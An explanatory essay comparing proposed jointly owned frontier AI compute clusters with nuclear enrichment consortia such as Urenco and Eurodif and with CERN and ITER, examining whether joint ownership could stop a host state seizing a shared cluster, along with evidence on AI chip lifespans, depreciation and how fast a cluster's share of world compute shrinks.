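# How jointly owned frontier AI clusters differ from nuclear and scientific consortia

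## Shared enrichment plants, research machines and AI clusters: the basic facts

In a consortium, several states or state-backed firms own and run one facility under an agreement. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium through one since the early 1970s, and European governments have run particle accelerators through another since the 1950s. Since about 2023, some researchers have proposed the same arrangement for the computing clusters that train and run the most capable AI models, often citing the older consortia as precedents.

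Part of the attraction of joint ownership is that the owners can restrain one another. But the host state controls the roads, electricity and police around a shared facility, so the host, or a faction within it, could take sole control of the facility in breach of the agreement. How much the nuclear experience helps with this risk depends on how the two kinds of facility physically compare and on what the older consortia were for. Their purposes make them weaker precedents than their popularity suggests.

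### Enrichment

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need fuel with roughly 3 to 5% U-235; World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* gives 3.5 to 5%. Weapons material has about 90% or more. To enrich uranium, operators turn it into a gas and feed it into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, the gas near the middle becomes very slightly richer in U-235, and pipes carry that gas to the next machine. A chain of centrifuges linked in this way is called a cascade.

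The separative work unit, or SWU, measures the effort of this sorting, and a plant's capacity is usually given in SWU per year. By the standard formula, if the waste still contains 0.3% U-235, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 3.5% takes a little over 4 SWU and a kilogram at 93% takes about 200. Most of the work of reaching 93% goes into the first few percent. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are U-235. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove about 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5%, and fewer than 200 more to reach 93%. An expert group reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2005 that reactor fuel at 3.5% has already had six-tenths of the separative work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and research-reactor fuel at 20% has had nine-tenths.

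### Four consortia

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. It came into force in July 1971, the year in which the three governments founded Urenco to develop the centrifuge and sell enrichment commercially. Under the treaty, which the UK Government published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), each country has the right to an equal interest in the joint companies. A Joint Committee with one representative per government supervises them and takes all its decisions unanimously. Urenco has a plant in each founding country and, since 2010, one in New Mexico. At the end of 2012 its capacity was 16.9 million SWU a year, and it supplied nearly 30% of the world market, according to Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*

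Eurodif was founded in 1973 to build one plant in France that would supply fuel for its members' own reactors. The members were France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran, whose shah lent $1 billion for the construction in 1974. Iran held its stake indirectly, through a Franco-Iranian company, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older process that pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, and France kept the barrier technology to itself. Iran cancelled its contracts after the 1979 revolution but later asked for the uranium. France refused, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. The plant closed after 33 years of operation, according to Nuclear Engineering International, once a centrifuge plant on the same site had replaced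 it.

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, they wanted to rebuild European science after the war by pooling money and expertise for machines that no single country could afford. CERN had 23 member states in 2024, each with one vote on its council.

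ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. In November 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement that created it. They want to find out whether fusion can release usefully more energy than it consumes. They share the cost, and each contributes largely by building components and shipping them to the site.

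### Which of them were meant to restrain anyone

The members of CERN and ITER share costs because they feared the size of the bill. They had little reason to fear what a partner might do with the machine. A host that seized the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, would gain an expensive instrument for studying protons and lose most of the people who know how to use it. This is missing from most discussions of a "CERN for AI". CERN is decent evidence that governments can jointly fund and run a large machine for seventy years, but almost no evidence that joint ownership can restrain a state that badly wants to misuse one, because nobody has had much reason to misuse CERN's machines.

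*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names CERN and ITER as models for a joint programme of AI safety research. For a body that would develop and distribute frontier AI, the paper uses a different set of models, organisations meant to hold dangerous technology. These include the IAEA's bank of reactor fuel and the Atomic Development Authority, which governments discussed after the Second World War but never created.

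The IAEA's expert group found that the founders of Urenco and Eurodif did not set up either enrichment consortium explicitly to prevent proliferation, although both ended up helping to do so. The main motive for Urenco was commercial, because three separate national programmes would have given each country a secure supply but not a competitive price. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a history that draws on released official documents, traces how Harold Wilson's government also used the centrifuge project to try to join the Common Market and weaken France's leading position there.

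The three governments also wanted to stop the technology and the material from spreading, and they believed that multinational management under joint political control would do this. Plans for an enrichment plant on German soil were politically sensitive at the time, so the partners put the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, under joint Dutch and German ownership, and had an international team run it. This is probably the clearest recorded case of partners using a shared plant to reassure each other about one of them.

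But the treaty did not restrain the partners equally. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the ban on helping a state to acquire them covers only states that had none. All three governments agreed that the joint companies would not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons, which binds the plant in Britain too. That limit became relevant in June 2026, when Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish a supply of reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) concluded that the treaty does not prohibit enrichment for submarine fuel, and that Britain could use the same technology to build a separate military plant outside the consortium. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain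 had reserved this possibility when the partners set up Urenco, though it is unclear whether anyone wrote the reservation down.

Eurodif was even more lopsided. France ran the plant, held the technology and already had nuclear weapons. The arrangement kept enrichment know-how from Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran, but did almost nothing to restrain France. In both consortia, then, the restraint fell mainly on the members without nuclear weapons. An AI consortium that hopes to restrain its most capable member on that member's own territory would be attempting something neither consortium was set up to do.

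Governments have considered nuclear schemes that put restraint first. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that states hand ownership and control of civil nuclear activities to an international agency. After India's nuclear test in 1974, a series of studies examined regional fuel centres and international plutonium stores, and one of them listed obstruction by the host country as a possible problem. The IAEA's expert group judged that all the initiatives of the 1970s and 1980s had failed, mainly because the parties could not agree what commitments a state should give to take part. The group concluded from Urenco and Eurodif that a multinational plant needs a solid economic justification. That is a reason to expect that any AI consortium that gets built will exist mostly for commercial or strategic reasons, with restraint as a secondary benefit.

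### AI clusters

An AI cluster is a data centre, or several linked ones, with enough AI chips to train or run frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI chip is a processor built for AI work; Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind. Engineers measure compute, or computing power, in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each.

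An AI cluster trains models and runs them. A current model is a vast set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, the chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of repetitions, and further rounds that reward good answers and successful actions, the weights encode whatever the model can do. During inference, which means running the finished model, the weights stay fixed and the chips apply them to each new request. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. The same cluster can usually both produce a model and run it for users.

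Inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, but training costs the same however many people use the model. Partners who split the training bill therefore each pay a fraction of it and get the whole model. This is the main financial argument for sharing, and the same reasoning produced CERN. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost about $480 million and the hardware of the leading cluster $3 billion. Extending past growth, it projects $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion for 2028. These are rough extrapolations, and some of the other forecasts it cites are at least ten times higher, but the argument for sharing holds at any of these prices.

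### Who proposes joint ownership, and why

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the most sweeping version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model above a set amount of compute and would make cloud providers enforce the ban. *MAGIC* suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Inside the facility, researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones, expand them slowly if they could prove them safe, and otherwise stop and wait. The site would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore.

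The proposal is now mainly of historical interest. No government has enacted the moratorium, developers routinely train far above that threshold, and Hausenloy and colleagues expressly left aside whether states would ever agree. They cite CERN and ITER as bodies that keep control of a technology by concentrating it in one place, but those bodies have that control only because few others can afford such machines. MAGIC's core is a ban on rivals, and no treaty imposes one on colliders.

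The *Blueprint* of November 2025 has nearly the opposite purpose. It has 29 authors, including a lead drafter at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and is written for "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and resources that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The United States, by comparison, holds about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The *Blueprint* argues that bridge powers must choose between dependency and weakness. Adopting American or Chinese systems would let the suppliers exploit them, for example by taking their data or cutting off service, while holding back would leave them behind economically and militarily. It proposes that they pool chips, researchers and data in a partnership that builds its own competitive models.

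Abecassis and colleagues favour a semi-distributed design with a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state. Members would share the costs and licences. They name CERN, Airbus, ITER, the satellite consortium Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents. They want the partnership to decide quickly, under an appointed leadership with operational autonomy, and to avoid the long consensus procedures that slowed earlier multinational projects. This is sensible for a partnership trying to catch up with OpenAI, but it conflicts with the unanimity rule that gives each Urenco government a veto.

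With fewer facilities than members, some members will not host one. The *Blueprint* says little about what a non-host could do if a host turned on it. It does warn against relying on rented foreign compute, because a provider with physical access might tamper with the models or cut off the supply. A partner with a core facility on its territory poses the same risks, and membership alone does not remove them.

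In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, sketches a "CERN for AI" in which companies and countries merge their frontier work into one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. He wants better safety research and a lead large enough that the project can take its time. Secure chips and data centres come first in his plan, partly to prevent theft and partly because one of his worst cases is someone illicitly taking over the project, and through it possibly the world. He wants outsiders to have very high confidence that nobody can remove the weights without a visible series of decisions involving many people, and that no participating organisation can secretly misuse the technology. A 2026 design by the philosopher William MacAskill addresses the same concern.

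These proposals have at least three different aims, which are to catch up with the leaders, to slow development down, and to prevent any one party from using the shared system unilaterally. Achieving one does not guarantee the others. A bridge-power partnership could build an excellent model and still lose it to its host. A working moratorium would increase the incentive to seize the only permitted facility, because whoever did so would face no competitor. The discussion from here on concerns the third aim, and whether joint ownership would stop one partner, above all the host, from using a shared cluster for its own ends.

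## What joint ownership protects against, and what each protection depends on

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, asked an expert group whether shared ownership could make enrichment and other sensitive nuclear work safer. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), covers Urenco and Eurodif and also discusses what happens if the host acts against its partners. Specialists often call the report by its document number, INFCIRC/640.

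The group judged every arrangement by its non-proliferation value and its assurance of supply. Non-proliferation value meant how far the arrangement reduced the risk that someone would divert or steal material, spread the technology, run a secret programme alongside the declared one, or take over the plant. Assurance of supply meant how confident members could be of getting their fuel at a competitive price and without political conditions.

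These aims often conflict. If every country buys from the existing suppliers, know-how does not spread, but the buyers depend on governments they may distrust. The group rated Eurodif highly as a non-proliferation model because France kept control of the technology and management. For the same reason, it expected the model to appeal mainly to states that wanted fuel and had little interest in running a plant. An AI consortium would face the same trade-off, because limiting a partner's access makes it safer to admit but gives it less reason to join. The group did not rank the options, citing the number of factors involved. Its members came from 26 countries, including Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan, which probably also made ranking harder.

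### When the host breaks out

The group's worst case for a shared plant is a host that "breaks out" by creating a political emergency, expelling the foreign staff and running the plant alone. The host also withdraws from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Withdrawal ends those inspections. Seizure is slightly broader, because a host, or a faction within it, can take over a shared facility without leaving any treaty. The group also worried that partners other than the host could use what they learned from the shared plant to build their own at home.

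Supply guarantees do not remove the problem. Glaser (2009) pointed out in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that enrichment capacity has to be located in some country. If the world ever gave up nuclear weapons, the few states with plants would be the ones able to rearm quickly.

The IAEA's expert group conceded that shared plants have the same weakness as national ones, but thought that multinational staff and intertwined operations reduce it. In one place the group says the Urenco model could make a unilateral breakout "extremely difficult". Elsewhere it says only that joint staffing may be an obstacle. No Urenco government is known to have tried to seize a plant, so the more cautious claim is better supported, and any confidence in the protections has to be based on how they work.

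### Six protections

Under joint consent, nobody can change what a facility is used for unless the partners agree. Urenco's Joint Committee, for example, must decide unanimously on safeguards, secrecy, the choice of customers, transfers of technology and the siting of major plants, while the company makes commercial decisions. Before Urenco could build in New Mexico, the three governments had to negotiate an agreement with the United States on how classified centrifuge information would enter the country and what could flow back. This kind of veto works on a government that wants to stay in the agreement, but does much less to restrain one that has decided to leave. Joint consent restrains a seizure only if the facility physically cannot do the new job without the partners' agreement, and Urenco's committee procedure does not create that dependence.

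Shared presence puts partners' staff and inspectors on site, where they can notice misuse. The IAEA group reasoned that because people of different nationalities have different interests, the risk of diversion falls as their involvement deepens, "provided that there is no collusion". At centrifuge plants, IAEA inspectors can enter the cascade halls at short notice and take samples that would reveal uranium enriched beyond the level the operator has declared. But the American Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Glaser quotes, concluded that inspection alone could not protect states that kept their word if national governments continued to produce nuclear material. Co-owners who run the machines every day should notice more than visiting inspectors.

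Shared presence protects against misuse only if the partners' staff are where the misuse would happen, can recognise it, and are free to tell their own governments. Eurodif's foreign shareholders owned part of the plant but had no part in operating it, so they had little or no shared presence. Shared presence is mainly a defence against secret misuse. If a host expels the partners' staff, the expulsion itself shows the partners that something is wrong, but they then have nobody inside to see what happens next.

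Response time is the protection that turns a warning into something useful. Breakout time runs from the decision to misuse a facility to the first dangerous result, and partners can intervene before the misuse pays only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

The IAEA's timeliness goals, which shape how often its inspectors visit, are based on the same reasoning. By the expert group's figures, enrichment barely passes this test, if it passes at all. The group estimated that an established plant could make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in as little as a few months. It hoped that a breakout would give the world warning within the three months "necessary to do something about it". The host would still have to turn the uranium into a weapon, which adds some time, but ElBaradei put the whole process at a matter of months for a state with a fully developed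 fuel cycle. Governments can improve detection with better instruments, but they have no comparable way to speed up the decision to respond, which depends on several of them agreeing that a partner has become an adversary.

Withholding know-how makes seizure less rewarding, because a host gains less if it cannot build, repair or reproduce the technology alone. Urenco originally shared its technology among all the partners, but it later extended its model to a plant in New Mexico, where the United States would get no access to the sensitive parts. Glaser examined this "black-box" approach in connection with a German proposal for an enrichment plant under multilateral control. He judged it workable but thought that support from the technology's current owners was far from assured.

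Withholding know-how from the host works only if the know-how stays secret and the host needs it soon. People can carry secrets out with them, as A.Q. Khan did when he took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan. A host that takes over a working centrifuge plant can also keep running it without knowing how to build another. If the centrifuges run for longer than it takes to make one bomb's worth of uranium, withholding the know-how limits the size of the host's programme but does not prevent the first weapon.

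This protection also conflicts with shared presence, because foreign staff who know the machines well enough to catch misuse also know enough to leak the technology. The IAEA group therefore thought the Urenco model suited partners who already had their own know-how, and preferred Eurodif where most partners had none. For an AI consortium of one leading country and several followers, that advice would favour keeping the followers away from the technology, but they would then lose their best chance of noticing what the leader does with it.

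Partners are mutually dependent when each needs the shared facility, or the others' supplies, and would lose by leaving. ITER's members create this dependence by making different components of the machine. Urenco, the consortium that people cite most often, had little of this protection for about its first two decades. Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, each of its three countries could design, manufacture and operate centrifuges by itself. After a reorganisation in 1993, Urenco concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany.

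The IAEA group also considered what would happen if one of the three left, which the treaty allows on a year's notice after the first ten years. It expected the departing country's existing plant to keep running, though sustaining it would become harder and more expensive. The country would have the most difficulty making centrifuges for new capacity and rebuilding a research programme. Because these effects are slow, mutual dependence stops a seizure only if the host would feel the loss before it benefited from the misuse. It also requires every partner to have poor alternatives to the consortium, which can change. Italy took 23% of Eurodif's output when the consortium began, but its nuclear programme slowed and it was obliged to take and pay for fuel that it could not use. It tried to renegotiate, and France ended up with a larger share of a less multinational company.

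Cost of breach covers the legal, political and economic penalties for breaking the agreement. The IAEA group wanted agreements to define a violation, specify who would judge it, and list measures that the partners could apply directly. It expected the IAEA, the other NPT members and the UN Security Council to back up the partners' response. It also suggested that a host could give up its right to leave the NPT, accept continued inspection in all circumstances, or promise to return equipment it had obtained through the consortium. The promise to return equipment offers little defence against seizure, because it relies on the host to keep its word after it has seized the equipment.

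Penalties deter a host only if it expects them to be imposed and to outweigh what it would gain. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It was hard to deter because it belonged to no consortium and had little trade to lose. Powerful hosts are also hard to deter, because they may be able to block penalties. Britain and France have both hosted consortium plants, and either can veto a Security Council resolution against itself.

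### When a difference matters

Enrichment plants and AI clusters differ in many ways, and listing the differences doesn't show whether the analogy between them holds. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a better way to judge analogies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains with an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, Bartha would list the facts used in the proof for rectangles and check whether any is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions, rather than count the resemblances between rectangles and boxes. A fact with no counterpart would be a critical disanalogy, but differences in features the proof doesn't use are harmless.

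The same method works for consortia, except that we examine how each protection works instead of examining a proof. A difference undermines a protection when the protection depends on a condition that AI clusters lack and nothing else supplies.

A difference between AI and nuclear consortia weakens a protection only if the protection's condition held in the nuclear case, AI clusters lack it, and nothing else supplies it. If the condition never held in the nuclear case, the precedent was weaker than people thought, and AI is no worse off by comparison. An AI consortium without mutual dependence, for example, would be in much the same position as Urenco in 1985. If AI clusters lack the condition but something else supplies it, such as a lock on the chips that requires several partners' keys, the protection survives, but the partners have to trust the lock. A difference that touches none of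 the conditions doesn't affect the comparison, however dramatic it is. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list among AI's distinguishing features that it can resemble human intelligence, which is true but has no bearing on whether a host can expel its partners' engineers.

The method's weak point is its starting assumption that, in the original case, the known features are clearly connected to the effect, as Bartha requires. That connection is certain in a geometric proof, but for Urenco it rests on an argument about incentives and machinery that no attempted seizure has tested.

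### The dispute over nuclear analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defends the nuclear comparison, which many specialists think should be dropped altogether. The defense is based on a review of 43 studies that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI. The studies cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

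Hatz found that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology is useful even if the two are not closely alike. Some writers have adapted the concept of mutual assured destruction into a theory in which states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. The analogy also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which is a reason to expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that freezes one country's lead. The plan's history also makes other radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took this one seriously. On this view, it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

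The review's selection rules favour this conclusion. Hatz left out works that did not engage with a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so most of the sample comes from people who had already found the comparison worth making. Still, the argument seems right within limits. Borrowing a concept requires little similarity between cases, so the argument justifies studying Urenco and Eurodif even if most of their protections turn out not to carry over. It does not justify predicting that joint ownership would restrain the host of an AI cluster, because that would require the conditions behind the effect to be present in both cases.

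The critics mostly attack a different use of the analogy. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a fairly sharp line between civil and military use, that moving reactors and centrifuges across borders is easy to notice, and that AI has neither advantage. They add that private firms dominate AI, with companies building 51 notable models in 2023 and governments building two. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, has no input as easy to restrict as enriched uranium, and gains strategic value by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. It recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as models instead.

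These are good reasons to doubt that governments could stop AI from spreading around the world. A consortium has the smaller task of stopping its own members from misusing one facility. The number of private developers affects what a partner could obtain elsewhere, and therefore how much the partners depend on each other, but it does not make the facility any easier to seize.

Other objections do affect the conditions these protections depend on. If the same model serves peaceful and harmful purposes, partners on site may not recognise misuse when they see it, and there are fewer clear changes of use for them to veto. If AI's value rises gradually, there may be no equivalent of the first bomb's worth of uranium, and so no agreed deadline for the partners to act. The AI Frontiers commentary allows that superintelligence might create such a threshold by giving its creator a lasting lead.

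The critics' case is weaker for chips. Even Klyman and Piliero accept that AI needs a physical input that only a few countries can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with the goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Belfield also finds the nuclear models more appealing because frontier training needs enormous, visible and expensive sites. He concedes that the case would weaken if more computing power stopped producing better models, if algorithms came to need much less of it, or if developers could spread training across many places. The AI Frontiers commentary replies that smugglers already move advanced chips past export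 controls and that the concentration of suppliers is temporary.

Export controls can keep chips from a state that does not yet have them, but a host that has just seized a working cluster already has its chips. The concentrated supply chain would affect the host later, by limiting how fast it could replace those chips or add more. Similarly, a country leaving Urenco would keep its plant but struggle to build another.

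## How long the shared asset keeps its value

Being unable to replace seized equipment hurts a host only once that equipment wears out or falls behind newer equipment. Enrichment plants and colliders stay useful for decades. AI chips also last longer than many people think, but a cluster can stop being one of the most powerful in two or three years because others are building new ones so quickly.

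### Plants and colliders

Gas centrifuges have few parts that wear, and well-made ones can spin for 20 years or more. Eurodif's plant, Georges Besse I, ran from 1979 to 2012. CERN still depends on the Proton Synchrotron of 1959 and the Super Proton Synchrotron of 1976, two of the smaller accelerators that protons pass through before entering the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), though engineers have replaced many of their parts. The LHC itself started up in 2008, and CERN plans to run it into the early 2040s.

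A working machine can stay in use long after a far more efficient rival makes it obsolete, as the French enrichment plant Georges Besse I did. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which needs roughly fifty times as much electricity per SWU as centrifuges do, and Urenco was already enriching uranium with centrifuges when it opened. France kept it running for three decades because it had already paid for the plant and had nuclear electricity next door.

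These assets also keep their value because competitors expand slowly. Urenco is adding two production lines at Almelo in the Netherlands, which will raise the plant's capacity from 5.1 million SWU a year to about 6.6 million, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). Urenco approved the first line in 2023 and expects the second to start in 2030. CERN faces even less pressure, since nobody has built a more powerful collider than the LHC.

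The size of the world's enrichment industry hardly matters to a weapons programme. Producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes around 5,000 separative work units (SWU), at about 200 SWU per kilogram. This is a thousandth of what the Almelo enrichment plant can do in a year. The amount of work needed will be the same in 2040, so a seized enrichment plant stays dangerous for as long as it runs, however many larger plants other countries build.

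### How long AI chips work

An AI chip's physical life is how long it works, its accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads its cost, and its frontier life is how long it helps train models that compete with the best. Much of the confusion about how long chips last comes from quoting one of these as if it were another.

The shortest estimate of a GPU's physical life is one to three years. Tom's Hardware reported it from an investor, who attributed it to an Alphabet AI architect whose name the outlet could not verify. Better evidence comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta's 448 A100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, and its 608 H100s, the model that followed in 2022. Delta's operators replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days,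 which is about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year.

Six replacements are too few to give precise rates, and the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. Delta's chips were also lightly used, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) describes a harder test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 older Nvidia chips at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

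Most of the higher figures count something other than dead chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is about nine interruptions per hundred chips a year, which people often repeat as a 9% failure rate. But as Zeoli notes, most memory errors clear after a restart. Titan, an older machine, did worse. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts double-bit errors in 3,093 of Titan's 19,319 chips, and another 1,127 failures in which a chip lost its connection to the computer. Cui and colleagues decline to compare Delta with Titan because the chips are generations apart, which seems right.

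Cloud companies have kept chips for much longer than three years. According to Zeoli, Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026 after nine years, Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and both dropped the K80 after about seven, though the chips still worked in each case.

But keeping a cluster running takes constant attention. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, about one every hour and a half, and many needed a reset or a technician. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its own AI clusters, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. At those rates, if a host lost access to repairs and every failure permanently removed a different machine, it would lose 22% to 46% of the cluster in a year. The real loss would be smaller because operators can fix many faults themselves, but a supplier that stopped repairs would still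 start to hurt the host within months.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the price of a chip over its expected useful life, so assuming a longer life lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profits. By 2023 the three largest cloud companies had mostly settled on six years, according to theCUBE Research, although Microsoft's filings give only a range of two to six. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. *GPU Useful Life*, a compilation of company filings, puts the cost to Amazon at $700 million in operating income, plus $600 million for servers retired early. That same month, Meta lengthened its estimate from 5 years to 5.5, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

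In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who had predicted the 2008 housing crash, called stretching assets' useful lives in this way "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Fortune, 2025). He estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Critics like Burry think a useful life of two or three years is more realistic.

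Their best argument concerns electricity. Each generation of chips does more work per watt, so a data centre with a fixed power supply loses potential income by keeping old chips running. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that once the gap is wide enough, an old chip becomes uneconomical to run even if it still works. Titan was retired for this kind of reason. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, it could have kept running, but the money and maintenance effort were better spent on its successor.

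Rental prices so far do not support the critics. Amazon rented out A100s for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later they rent for between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli estimates that electricity and space cost about $0.40 an hour, so the chips still earn around three times their running cost. The cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029. One-year contracts for H100s fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 but had recovered to $2.35 by March. Much of the work for old chips is inference, which does not need the newest hardware. Analysts writing in SiliconANGLE (2025) had predicted this, and they expected accounting lives to shrink only from six years to about five. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, was also not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

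This evidence comes from a period of shortage, and rents could fall quickly if supply caught up with demand. Rajgopal (2026) adds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips still working does not prove the accounting is right. A chip can run for eight years but earn most of its money in the first three. In Zeoli's model, an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earns about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two.

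A consortium would face this argument whenever a partner left and wanted its money back. Under the usual method, which writes off the same amount every year for six years, that $40,000 chip is still worth $26,700 after two years. Under a method that writes off more in the early years, as Zeoli recommends, it is worth $19,000. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the difference is about $760 million, so the partners should choose the method before they buy anything.

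### A cluster's shrinking share

How long a cluster stays at the frontier depends far less on wear than on how fast larger ones are built. Since August 2024, the record for the largest AI data centre by computing power has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. At that rate, a consortium that opened the world's largest site would have about an eleventh of the record holder's computing power two years later.

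Unless its owners renew it, a cluster's share of the world's compute falls as the world's stock grows. If that stock multiplies by *g* each year, a cluster that starts with a share *s* has a share of *s*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Chip failures at the rate seen at Delta are too rare to change this result. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to around the computing power of 20 million H100 chips. If tripling continued, a 10% share would fall to 1.1% in two years.

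Growth has since slowed a little. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock would grow about 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for annual growth in compute capacity is also 2.6. At that pace, a 10% share of the stock would shrink to about 1.5% after two years.

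| Yearly growth of world compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (average since 2022) | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 times (2025) | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 2.6 times (latest) | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 times (a hypothetical slowdown) | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.0% |

The average since 2022 is an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

Starting with a 10% share would be very ambitious. That is two million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even if every chip kept working, falling to 1.5% would take a consortium from OpenAI's position to that of a minor developer.

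A cluster can remain useful even as its share falls. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, held the size record in September 2024 and lost it the following year. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, plus part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a premium, but the deal shows that a leading developer still wanted the cluster.

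### What renewal does to the partners

Urenco spent €611 million on plant and other long-term assets in 2025, a year of expansion, according to its *Full Year 2025 Audited Results*. To hold 10% of world compute, an AI consortium would have to buy about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is more than it owned at the start of the year, and 8.3 million in 2027. Whether governments can pay for this or need companies to is a question about ownership, but either way somebody has to agree to pay again every two or three years.

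A treaty cannot settle in advance who pays and how much computing each partner gets. The Treaty of Almelo barred its members from leaving for the first ten years. Nvidia has released a new generation of AI chips about every two years, so at that pace an AI treaty with the same commitment would cover about five generations. The partners would have to keep renegotiating their payments and shares.

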